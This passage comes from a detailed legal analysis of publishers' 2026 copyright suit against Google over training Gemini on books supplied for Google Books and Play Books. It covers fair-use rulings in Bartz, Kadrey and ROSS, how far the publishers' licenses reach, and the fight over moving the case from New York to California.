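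Google would then have to prove that the copying was fair use. If it succeeded, the publisher would lose and would have no contract claim either, because Google had never promised not to analyze the file. If Google failed, it would be liable for making the copy even if it had never trained a model on it.

In the second version, the contract also lets Google use the file for "improving services". Under *Boosey*, a publisher that accepted broad wording is bound by its reasonable meaning, so the argument would be about what "improving" and "services" cover. "Services" could mean only the ebook store or everything Google offers. "Improving" might not include creating a new product, and Google's 2017 general terms list developing new services separately from improving existing ones. LaMDA was not a public product when Google introduced it in 2021, so Google might have to explain which service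 the copying improved.

If the judge found that the contract clearly allowed training, Google would win without needing fair use. If both readings were reasonable, a jury could look at evidence outside the contract, such as emails from the negotiations or what Google told publishers when they joined. The internal note about "restrictive licenses" might help the publisher, but only if it referred to this kind of contract. Because the publisher has the burden of proof on license scope, it would lose that issue if the jury found the evidence evenly balanced.

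## 2025 and 2026: how the source of the books weighs in fair use

No court appears to have ruled on a case like the plaintiffs', in which a company trains a model on books it was given for another purpose. The closest decisions involve developers that bought books, downloaded pirated ones or copied a competitor's work. Two California judges held in June 2025 that training a large language model on books was transformative, but they disagreed about whether a developer must separately justify how it got its copies and whether competition from AI-written books counts as harm.

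### Anthropic's bought and pirated books

The fullest treatment of source copies is the *Order on Fair Use* that Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23, 2025. Three authors had sued Anthropic over the books used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, starting with the 196,640 books in Books3. It later bought millions of print books, many of them used, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and scanned files in a permanent "research library" and copied selections from it to train particular models.

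Alsup asked what Anthropic had used each copy for. He held that the training copies were fair use, comparing the model to a reader who learns to write from good books. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users infringing text. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and Alsup compared them to the limits on Google's snippets.

He also excused scanning the books Anthropic had bought, but on a narrower ground than the one he gave for training. Anthropic had paid for a print copy of each book and replaced it with a digital copy that it did not share outside the company. In his view, Anthropic had only changed the format of books it was entitled to keep.

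Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library copies. Anthropic had gathered them in case they proved useful, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Each replaced a copy it could have bought. Alsup wrote that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". He thought this would be true even if a developer immediately used a pirated copy for training and then deleted it, but he did not base his decision on that point. The New York plaintiffs make a similar argument, that Google infringed as soon as it made a source copy.

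He declined to rule for Anthropic on copies its engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because the company had disclosed too little about them. Anthropic had to prove its defense, so he held the missing information against it. Google would have the same problem with any file whose use it could not account for.

### Meta's downloads and market dilution

Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later and took a different view of source copies. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models, and argued that the downloading infringed copyright even apart from the training. Chhabria answered that calling the downloading piracy assumed the conclusion, since a fair use analysis determines whether the copying was unlawful. Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, so he judged the downloading by that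 purpose. He said the source might matter if the downloads had helped the pirate libraries survive, but the authors had no evidence that they had.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the judge was mainly concerned about the market. He predicted that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. A model trained on biographies might do little harm to sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but he expected lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson to lose readers. The market for typical romance and spy novels could be harmed too.

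Alsup had dismissed the same worry, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing works. Chhabria called that an "inapt analogy" because one person with a model can generate countless works with a tiny fraction of the effort. But the authors suing Meta had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that Chhabria thought the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm because Meta's use was so transformative.

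The ruling covers only those thirteen authors. In June 2026 they asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already reached different results, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office published an analysis in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but its opinions on fair use do not bind judges. It concluded that training a model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, and that how transformative it is depends on what the finished model does and how the developer deploys it.

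The Office's position on the source of the copies fell between those Alsup and Chhabria later adopted. It thought knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use without settling the question. It accepted market dilution as a form of harm and would also count lost licensing fees where a market for training licenses exists or is likely to develop. Its views on dilution and licensing apply to Google Play Books, but its view on illegal access does not clearly apply, because a book that a publisher uploaded for sale is not pirated and Google did not bypass security to get it.

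### The first appeal and the cases still pending

The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to address fair use in AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The dispute concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, attach to court opinions. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search engine. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, ROSS asked for a license, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of their questions from the headnotes.

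*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided on September 29, 2026, affirmed that ROSS's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. ROSS's tool answered questions with passages from public court opinions and wrote no text of its own. The ruling therefore does not decide whether training a generative model such as Gemini is fair use. It also does not bind courts in New York or California.

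Its reasoning could still help the plaintiffs. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court focused on the product rather than the training. Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but found the headnotes quicker to use. The court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying." Google can reply that ROSS aimed one product at one competitor, while Gemini is a general tool not built to replace any particular book.

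| Decision | How the developer got the works | Training | Acquisition of the copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Bought print books and scanned them | Fair use | Fair use, as a change of format |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Downloaded books from pirate collections | Fair use | Not fair use for copies kept in the library |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Downloaded books from pirate libraries | Fair use, because the authors had no evidence of dilution | Judged together with the training |
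| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | Used a contractor that copied a competitor's headnotes | Not fair use | A footnote criticized how ROSS had sought access |

The next ruling on a generative model could come from New York. Judge Stein, who heard the Rosetta ebook case in 2001, now presides over the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, which were moving toward summary judgment in September 2026. On September 1 the Justice Department filed a statement in those suits supporting OpenAI's position. According to *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), the department's main argument is that training is highly transformative and that courts should consider any infringing output separately.

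The department also called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*), taking the opposite side from the Copyright Office. It argued that compulsory payment would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The department was stating the government's interest, and Stein is free to disagree.

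In California, Judge Lee is hearing a suit by music publishers who say Anthropic trained Claude on their song lyrics. She also has the older case against Google, so her view of training could directly affect the book publishers' suit against Google if it moves to California. On October 21 she appeared open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

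A ruling in the authors' suit against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which also concerns Books3, will come later than the parties expected. Judge Charles Breyer's clerk moved the summary judgment hearing from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

### What *Warhol* and *Internet Archive* add in New York

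Two recent decisions will shape the argument if the publishers' case stays in New York. One is the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a case that arose from a limited license. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as the reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made 15 more works from the photograph. In 2016 his foundation charged the publisher Condé Nast $10,000 to use one of them on the cover of a magazine about Prince.

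The Court held that this use had much the same purpose as the photograph, which Goldsmith also licensed to magazines, and that the first factor favored her. It considered only the use she had challenged, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. When the original and the new use have similar purposes and the new use is commercial, the copier needs another justification for copying. The Court did not hold that exceeding the 1984 license made the use unfair.

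In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit held that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books was not fair use, even though the print copies had been lawfully acquired. The nonprofit library scanned print books and lent the digital copies, normally to one reader at a time for each print copy that it or a partner library owned. Hachette and three other publishers sued over 127 titles. The court found that the digital copies served the same purpose as the originals and competed with the ebooks that publishers license to libraries.

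The publishers in that case did not produce figures showing lost sales, but the court put the burden on the Archive to show that it had done no harm, and found its evidence unconvincing. Meta won because the other side lacked evidence of harm, and the Archive decision could make it harder for Google to win the same way. Chhabria noted, however, that under the same decision owners may first have to identify the market they say the copying harmed.

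Neither ruling overturned the 2015 decision on Google Books. The Second Circuit contrasted the Archive's lending with search, which gives people information about a book without supplying the book. Training falls between the two, because a trained model does not normally give people the original to read but does much more than help them find a book.

### Whether knowledge and bad faith count

The Copyright Act lets judges consider matters beyond its four fair use factors, which do not include good faith. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court wrote that fair use presupposes good faith. *The Nation* had obtained Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs without permission and printed passages before *Time* could run the extract it had contracted to publish. The Court counted the magazine's knowledge that the manuscript was "purloined" against it, but also gave heavy weight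 to the loss of Ford's right to publish first and the canceled *Time* deal.

The Court has since grown doubtful that bad faith matters to fair use. In a 1994 case about a rap parody, it said that asking for permission and being refused does not count against someone whose use is otherwise fair. It repeated its doubt in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), where Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code after license talks failed. In *Warhol* it judged purpose by what the copier did with the work rather than what the copier intended.

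The Second Circuit's main authority is *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), which is unrelated to ROSS Intelligence. NXIVM gave its training manual only to people who paid for its seminars and promised to keep it secret. One of them passed it to Rick Ross, a critic of cults, who published reports quoting it. The case resembles the claim about publishers' books in that material supplied for one purpose was used for another.

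The court assumed that Ross knew his access was unauthorized. It said the trial judge should have counted this against him under the first factor, but still found that his defense would probably succeed because the reports criticized the manual. A concurring judge, Dennis Jacobs, argued that bad faith should not count at all. The Supreme Court has weakened *NXIVM* without overruling it, so a New York trial judge would probably still give bad faith a little weight.

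The California judges gave bad faith no weight. Alsup said Anthropic's bad faith was not the basis for his decision, and noted that the Ninth Circuit had not revisited whether bad faith matters to fair use since *Warhol*. Chhabria found the law unsettled and thought bad faith would not have changed the result for Meta.

LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) reports that Judge Bove raised the subject at the June 2026 argument in the ROSS appeal. The court later described in a footnote how ROSS had tried to use an investor's Westlaw login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice to ask for an account. Brinsa reports that the court said good faith weighed against ROSS to whatever extent it still matters.

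Publishers gave Google the files or opened their websites to its crawler, so Google did not need a borrowed login. To establish bad faith, the plaintiffs would instead have to show that Google knew a new use was not allowed and went ahead anyway. The internal warning that fair use would be riskier for Play Books is some evidence of that, but it will probably affect damages more than fair use.

### Training compared with search

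Google's best argument on the purpose of the use relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where both judges called training transformative even for books taken from pirate sites. Google got the disputed books from publishers or from libraries that owned them. Alsup objected to Anthropic's library because the company had taken copies it could have bought. In a footnote, he distinguished an earlier case about a plagiarism checker whose users had agreed to let it keep the papers they submitted. Google can argue that it too already held its copies with the owners' consent, or under a ruling that allowed the scans.

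Google can also argue that training is a non-expressive use, which extracts information from a text without passing the author's wording on to readers. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2015 for search and word counts. Google's June 2026 policy paper offers less support here because it defended training on the public web rather than on ebooks that publishers had uploaded for sale.

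The plaintiffs can respond that the uses approved in 2015 helped readers find a book, while Gemini may instead answer the reader's question directly. A student can ask it to explain price elasticity and never open an economics textbook, and another user can ask it to write a courtroom thriller. *Warhol* requires Google to justify each new use, and the ROSS appeal suggests that a company's internal training does not by itself count as a new purpose.

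Gemini overlaps more with a textbook than with a novel, because students often turn to Mankiw for explanations that Gemini can also give, while most readers of *The Fifth Season* want that particular story. But copyright protects only the way the author of a textbook expressed its economic ideas, not the ideas themselves.

A use can fall outside a license and still have a new purpose, so the limit on the publishers' permission does not decide the purpose factor. Whatever the Partner Program terms allowed, the plaintiffs need to show that the purpose of training is too close to that of the books, or that the use is too poorly justified.

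### The kind of work and the amount copied

The nature of the works slightly favors the plaintiffs, more so for novels than for journal articles. Alsup counted this factor against Anthropic because it had chosen books for the quality of their writing. The plaintiffs cite Google's choice of copyrighted books to make a similar point. But in the 2015 case, the factor made almost no difference.

In weighing the amount copied, Alsup applied the 2015 court's reasoning about copying whole books to AI training. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained without the authors' books, but he required only that using them be reasonably necessary.

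One of the plaintiffs' own quotations helps Google. If models trained only on public-domain books did worse on benchmarks, Google can argue that it needed modern ones. The plaintiffs can respond that Google did not need to get them free, because it could have licensed some. The engineer's remark about not making deals for data Google already had suggests that it used what was easiest to get. The Third Circuit's distinction between ease and necessity would help the plaintiffs, though ROSS had an adequate free alternative, and by Google's internal account public-domain books were not adequate.

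### Lost sales, licenses and competing books

Market harm could decide the case, and some of the harms the plaintiffs allege depend more than others on where Google got the books.

Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as displacing purchases "copy for copy". His reasoning would have allowed Google to buy print books and scan them, as Anthropic also did. Google already had the publishers' files, so the harm to any one book is small by this measure, because Google avoided buying at most one more copy of each title, perhaps a used one that would have earned the publisher nothing.

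Lost licensing income could be larger. Google can quote both California judges, who held that authors are not entitled to a market for AI training licenses. Part of their reasoning is that the argument for such harm is circular, since a fair use needs no license and counting the missing fee as harm assumes that the use is unfair. The trial judge in the ROSS case disagreed and held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Sag thought the judge was wrong to rank market harm above the other factors but saw some sense in the finding, because ROSS meant to replace Westlaw.

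The plaintiffs have better precedents in New York. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted against Texaco the fees publishers lost when its scientists photocopied journal articles, because there was a working system for buying photocopying licenses. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it ruled against a service that let clients search television news and watch the clips, partly because Fox could have charged for that use. Alsup distinguished both cases, reasoning that those owners had lost income from rights the Copyright Act gives them. The Second Circuit also limited when lost licensing fees count, holding in 2015 that licenses to show long extracts were irrelevant to a search tool.

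The evidence of a market for training licenses is mixed. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licenses in 2024 but let the talks lapse. Alsup noted that another large technology company soon reached a licensing deal with one publisher. Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licenses. But Chhabria noted that publishers generally do not hold the right to license books for training, which authors keep, and that no organization licenses these rights collectively.

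That would complicate Hachette's claim to lost fees more than Turow's. Journal publishers such as Elsevier often own the copyright in their articles, so they may have fewer permissions to collect. Google would struggle to argue that bargaining was impractical, since it already had contracts with thousands of publishers.

The authors suing Meta lacked evidence of market dilution, and the plaintiffs suing Google could try to supply it. They would need to show that Gemini's output reduces sales of particular kinds of book. Chhabria's examples suggest that this would be easier to prove for ordinary genre fiction and instructional books than for famous novels. A judge in New York could reject the dilution theory, as Alsup did. Dilution also has little to do with where Google got its copies. Gemini would compete with a thriller to the same extent whether Google took the text from Play Books or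 from a pirate site, and a copy that Google never used for training would not lead to any competition.

Gemini's alleged reproduction of a section of Mankiw's textbook is a more familiar kind of harm. Alsup stressed that infringing output would have made *Bartz* a different case, and Chhabria found that Llama could not produce enough of the authors' text to matter. One near-verbatim passage does not show that people can use Gemini in place of the textbook. If the plaintiffs could get long passages from many books with ordinary requests, Google's comparison with snippets would be much weaker.

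### Whether Count I stands apart from training

*Bartz* looks better for the plaintiffs than *Kadrey* on source copies, but it may help them less than they hope. Alsup judged Anthropic's library separately from its training, but he treated the working copies that engineers made from the library for a training set as part of the training, and therefore as fair. If Google lawfully held an ebook, copied it into a training set and trained on it, the same reasoning could excuse that copy too.

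The plaintiffs could distinguish their case from Anthropic's by who owned the copies. Anthropic owned the print books it scanned, and US law lets the owner of a lawful copy keep or sell it. Google held publishers' files under contracts that limited their use, and it had to return the library books it borrowed. Alsup described the scans in the Google Books cases as made directly for fair uses such as search and protected from unauthorized use by technical measures and legal agreements. Moving those scans into a training collection would not fit that description.

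A New York judge would probably look at the use rather than count files. In the *HathiTrust* case, the Second Circuit considered full-text search separately from providing books to readers with print disabilities, and *Warhol* supports the same method. The result under Count I would then depend on what Google made each source copy for:

| If Google's records show that it | Probable treatment of the source copy |
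| --- | --- |
| Copied the book from a service into a training set and trained on it | Judged with the training, unless the judge finds a separate use |
| Copied the book into a general collection for possible future uses | Needs its own justification, as Anthropic's library did |
| Copied the book for training but rejected it before training began | Unsettled: Google could call the copying a necessary step in selecting data |
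| Let its training software read the files a service already held | Perhaps no separate source copy to challenge, leaving only the training copies in Count III |

Count I adds the most in the second case. If Google had built a permanent store of publishers' ebooks for whatever its AI teams might want, the plaintiffs could lose on training and still win on the store. Their claim would be weaker under Chhabria's approach, because he would ask whether Google's ultimate purpose in collecting the books was training. But Meta had downloaded the copies in his case for that purpose, and Google would find it harder to use the same reasoning to defend copying a book it never used.

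## January to December 2026: from California to New York, and where the case stands

Hachette and Cengage first tried to join the older California case against Google, and their claim about books supplied for limited uses emerged during that attempt. As of early December 2026, there is no known decision from Judge Eumi Lee on whether the California case can go ahead as a class action, or from Judge Loretta Preska on whether to send the New York suit to California.

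### The California case up to the end of 2025

The California case began on July 11, 2023, and now combines the claims of book authors, led by Jill Leovy, and visual artists, led by Jingna Zhang. Their *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that Google copied works when it collected them and again during training, and that a permanent copy ended up in the model's parameters.

In September 2025, Lee dismissed the claims over ten AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Gemini was not among the ten. She also dismissed all claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, but some of the infringement claims went ahead.

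The authors and artists then asked Lee to certify several classes, including one for books. Their definitions had changed during the case, and before the hearing Lee told them to state exactly which classes they wanted, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. She also halted discovery until she decided whether to certify the classes. The proposed book class includes publishers that own copyrights. Journal articles appear to fall outside it, since Google counts them among the subjects the publishers added in New York.

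### The publishers ask to join

On January 15, 2026, Hachette and Cengage asked Lee to let them intervene, or join the existing lawsuit as parties. According to the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers Move to Intervene in Class Action Suit Against Google for Generative AI Product*, they acted then because the authors were trying to certify a class that included publishers, and Google had objected that the interests within such a class were too complicated. The publishers thought they could help answer that objection.

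Google opposed the request, mainly because it came late. The case was two and a half years old, the period for gathering evidence was about to close, and Google had served Hachette with a subpoena in March 2025. Google also questioned whether the publishers owned six of the ten sample works in their proposed complaint.

In their *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026), filed on February 5, Cengage and Hachette answered that they could not have known how the case would affect them until the authors proposed their classes. On ownership, they said publishers routinely acquire exclusive rights from authors in return for royalties. The registration for *Principles of Economics*, for example, names Mankiw, but Cengage controls the publishing rights under a contract with him.

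### When the limited-use claim first appeared

Judging by the passages made public, the publishers based their proposed January complaint on pirated and paywalled copies, not on the books they had supplied to Google. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The shadowy allegations v. Google asserted by book authors, now publishers* (2026) notes that even the piracy allegation seemed to rest on Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that included pirated books, rather than on direct downloads from a pirate library. In its answer to a similar complaint by the authors, Google admitted creating the Infiniset and C4 datasets but said it did not know enough to admit or deny the other allegations about them.

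Three weeks later, the publishers raised the limited-use argument in their reply. They told Lee that they and other publishers had agreements with Google for specific uses by Google Books. Copying beyond the scope of those agreements, including for training, "would be infringement", they wrote. But they had seen only the redacted record, and did not yet allege that Google had copied books in this way.

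With the reply, they filed a sworn statement by Jessica Stitt, who manages Cengage's anti-piracy work. She said that Cengage had agreements with Google for "specific limited uses" of its works by Google Books, and that it had not authorized Google to use the works beyond those agreements, including for AI training. Her statement is better evidence than anything in the July complaint that at least one plaintiff supplied books under a contract. But she did not quote the contracts, and a judge would have to read them to decide whether training was outside their scope.

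By July 10, the publishers had accused Google of what had earlier been only a hypothetical. In January they had written that Google used pirated and paywalled sources to "amass a massive corpus of source material". In July they used almost the same phrase, but their list of sources now began with works that Google had "obtained for strictly limited purposes" for Google Books and its other services.

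| | Proposed complaint, January 2026 | Complaint, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Northern District of California | Southern District of New York |
| Plaintiffs | Hachette and Cengage | Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, Turow and Turow's company |
| Sample works | 10 | 17, including five journal articles |
| Alleged sources of the copies | Pirate sites and paywalled sites | Google Books, Google Play Books and Google Scholar; also pirate sites and paywalled sites |

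The authors in California may have been pursuing the subject before the publishers raised it. In their February reply, the publishers cited an existing dispute in the authors' case over evidence about Google Books.

### The February hearing and the new suit

On February 20, Lee heard arguments on class certification and the publishers' request. Bloomberg Law reported that she questioned whether it was practical, or even possible, to group the claims of potentially thousands of authors and artists into classes.

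Lee also had doubts about the publishers. According to transcript extracts that Google (2026) later filed, she was "a little bit troubled" that many of their points had not been in their original papers. When their lawyer conceded that the case was probably not the right one for publishers if she refused to certify a class, Lee replied that this seemed to be "hedging your bets again", which she called problematic.

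Nearly five months passed without a ruling on either question. On July 10, Hachette and Cengage filed the New York suit with three new plaintiffs and asked Lee to let them withdraw their request to intervene. The Association of American Publishers said the publishers were suing "at this time" to preserve all their claims, including important ones outside the class proposed in California. In February, the publishers had told Lee that none of their claims went beyond the authors' core allegations.

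The publishers may have timed their suit to meet the three-year limit on copyright claims. They sued one day before the third anniversary of the first California complaint, which Google could argue had alerted copyright owners to the alleged copying. A pending class action normally pauses the time limit for the individual claims of people in the proposed class, but not for claims outside it. The Supreme Court held in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) that it also does not pause the limit for a new class action. The association did not mention the time limit, so this explanation is an inference from the dates.

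### Google asks for its legal fees

On July 14, Google asked Lee to allow the withdrawal only if the publishers and their lawyers paid what it had spent opposing the request. It accused them of bad faith and "gamesmanship", and cited a federal law that lets judges make lawyers pay the extra costs they cause by multiplying proceedings unreasonably and vexatiously.

In January, Google told the publishers that they were free to bring a separate case. In its July filing, it cited the New York suit as proof that copyright owners could protect themselves without a class action in California. Three weeks later, it sought to move that suit to California. Google can reconcile these positions by saying that it meant suits over the publishers' own works, not a second class action in another state.

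In August, Lee let the publishers withdraw and refused to award Google attorneys' fees, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion* (2026). But she was concerned that they had filed their new case "3,000 miles away", and called this "a tactic that will surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources". Her remarks do not bind Preska, but Google could cite them in New York as the view of the judge who knows the California case best.

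### The arguments over transfer

Google wrote to Preska on August 4 about its plan to file a motion to transfer the suit to the Northern District of California. Google relies on the first-filed rule, under which the earlier of two similar federal cases normally takes priority. A judge can make an exception if convenience clearly favors the second court or if special circumstances justify it.

The plaintiffs' letter opposing the transfer is known mainly through Google's August 10 reply, which quotes parts of it. The table also draws on what the plaintiffs wrote about New York in their complaint.

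| Issue | Google | Plaintiffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap between the suits | The plaintiffs and their authors belong to the class proposed in California, and both suits concern the training of the same models | Some of their claims fall outside that class |
| Witnesses and evidence | The main witnesses, technical work and training records are at Google's California headquarters | Google has AI and licensing staff in New York |
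| Connection to New York | Three of the five plaintiffs are based elsewhere, and the proposed class is worldwide | New York is the historic center of US publishing, Hachette and Elsevier have their headquarters there, and its courts heard the Google Books case |
| Earlier choice of court | Hachette and Cengage told Lee that a substantial part of the events took place in her district | Google has itself filed several suits in New York, including one about Gemini in June 2026 |
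| Agreements about where to sue | Named plaintiffs have agreements with Google that specify California courts | There is a license that specifies New York courts |

Google has a strong argument that the two suits overlap. Most of the New York suit concerns how Google trained Gemini, and Lee has already supervised more than eighteen months of discovery on that subject. Google also says that the suits divide claims over the same works, citing Steven Almond, a named plaintiff in California. If a book's author and publisher sued over it in different courts, the two judges could reach different results, even though the law normally allows only one statutory award per work.

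The location of the evidence is less clear for the supplied books than for training in general. Engineers in California can explain what Google put into a training set, but some of the people who negotiated with publishers, and can explain what Google had permission to do, may be in New York. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs list a former managing director of global partnerships for news and publishing among Google's past AI staff in New York. Google answers that its New York employees are irrelevant because the employees and records that matter are in California.

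Moving the case could also help the plaintiffs find evidence. Google points out that the documents, depositions and technical records already gathered are in California. These probably include the best available evidence of whether Google copied Play Books files. But Lee has halted discovery there, and confidentiality orders cover much of the record, so a transfer might not give the publishers quick access.

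### How the supply agreements affect where the case is heard

A forum-selection clause is a contract term that specifies which courts will hear disputes between the parties. Google told Preska that the plaintiffs "do not and cannot contest" that some of them have agreements with Google that specify California. Google did not say in the August 10 letter which plaintiffs had signed or what the agreements covered. They could be the terms for the Partner Program or Google Play Books, or they could cover an unrelated service such as advertising.

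If the agreements are supply agreements, they may help determine where the publishers can sue, as well as what Google could do with the books. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges should enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but exceptional cases. Before applying that rule, Preska would have to decide whether the clause covers a copyright claim.

The plaintiffs could cite the Second Circuit's decision in *Phillips v. Audio Active* (2007). A musician had signed a recording contract that required any lawsuit arising out of it to take place in England. The court held that the clause covered his claim for breach of contract but not his copyright claims, because his rights in the songs came from owning them, not from the contract.

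The publishers have likewise sued only for infringement. But they also allege that Google exceeded the permissions it had negotiated with its partners, which ties their claim more closely to the contracts than Phillips's was. A clause covering any dispute "relating to" an agreement would be harder for them to avoid than one limited to disputes "arising out of" it. Publishers did not supply the library scans, so a clause in a supply agreement might not cover them.

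Google would also have to show Preska the agreements it relied on. If they were supply agreements, she could see both where the parties had agreed to sue and what the agreements allowed Google to do with the books.

Little is known about the plaintiffs' New York license either. Google complains that the plaintiffs did not identify it, did not say that any of them had signed it, and did not argue that it covers their claims. A New York clause in a license held by one of the plaintiffs would weaken Google's argument as it applies to that plaintiff. It would also suggest that at least one publisher had negotiated terms different from those in Google's agreements that specify California.

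### Which court's precedents would apply

If the case moves, Ninth Circuit precedent will apply to fair use as well as license scope. The Ninth Circuit held in *Newton v. Thomason* (1994) that a judge who receives a transferred case follows the federal law of her own circuit. The Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision would bind the judge in either place.

Google would therefore be leaving the circuit where it won the Google Books case. It could still cite that ruling in California, but Judge Lee would not have to follow it. The plaintiffs could no longer rely on Second Circuit decisions as binding precedent, though those decisions counted lost licensing fees as market harm and ruled against the Internet Archive's book lending. The June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta came from the Northern District of California, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another, so Lee could disagree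 with both.

A transfer might not change how a judge reads the supply agreements. Courts interpret contracts under state law, and many contracts name the state whose law applies. If New York law governs an agreement, a California judge could still apply New York's presumption that a disputed term is a promise rather than a condition.

### Where both cases stand

PayAuthors reported that Preska heard argument on October 8 and reserved decision. The court's entry for the hearing does not indicate how she is likely to rule. As of December 6, 2026, there is no known ruling, answer from Google, motion to dismiss or trial schedule. Google has therefore not yet had to admit or deny in this case that it copied the supplied books.

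Her next decision may not end the dispute, because the October argument concerned Google's letter about a motion it planned to file. She could allow a formal motion and ask for more written argument before deciding. Under the first-filed rule, a judge can also pause the later suit instead of moving it.

All five plaintiffs and the publishers Macmillan and McGraw Hill also sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in New York. The court there transferred that case to California in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge Chhabria* (2026). The publishers asked for Judge Vince Chhabria, who had decided the authors' case against Meta, and said that Meta agreed. On October 22 he ruled that the two cases were related, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta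 is related to Kadrey* (2026). The transfer does not bind Preska, and Meta may have had different contracts with the publishers, but Google can cite the transfer as an example.

If Preska moves the Google suit, it will probably go to Lee. Lee has already accepted a new case against Google, by EVOX Productions, as related to the older one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World described the publishers' suit as the only one against Google not before her.

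Lee still had not ruled on class certification in October, eight months after the hearing. By then, seven textbook authors had asked to join the California case and lead a subclass. The existing plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the proposed book class already covered textbook authors, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). Google called the request "too little, too late" and said the textbook authors' points supported its view that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for each work. It could also use that argument against the class proposed in New York. Lee is due to hear the request on January 6, 2027.
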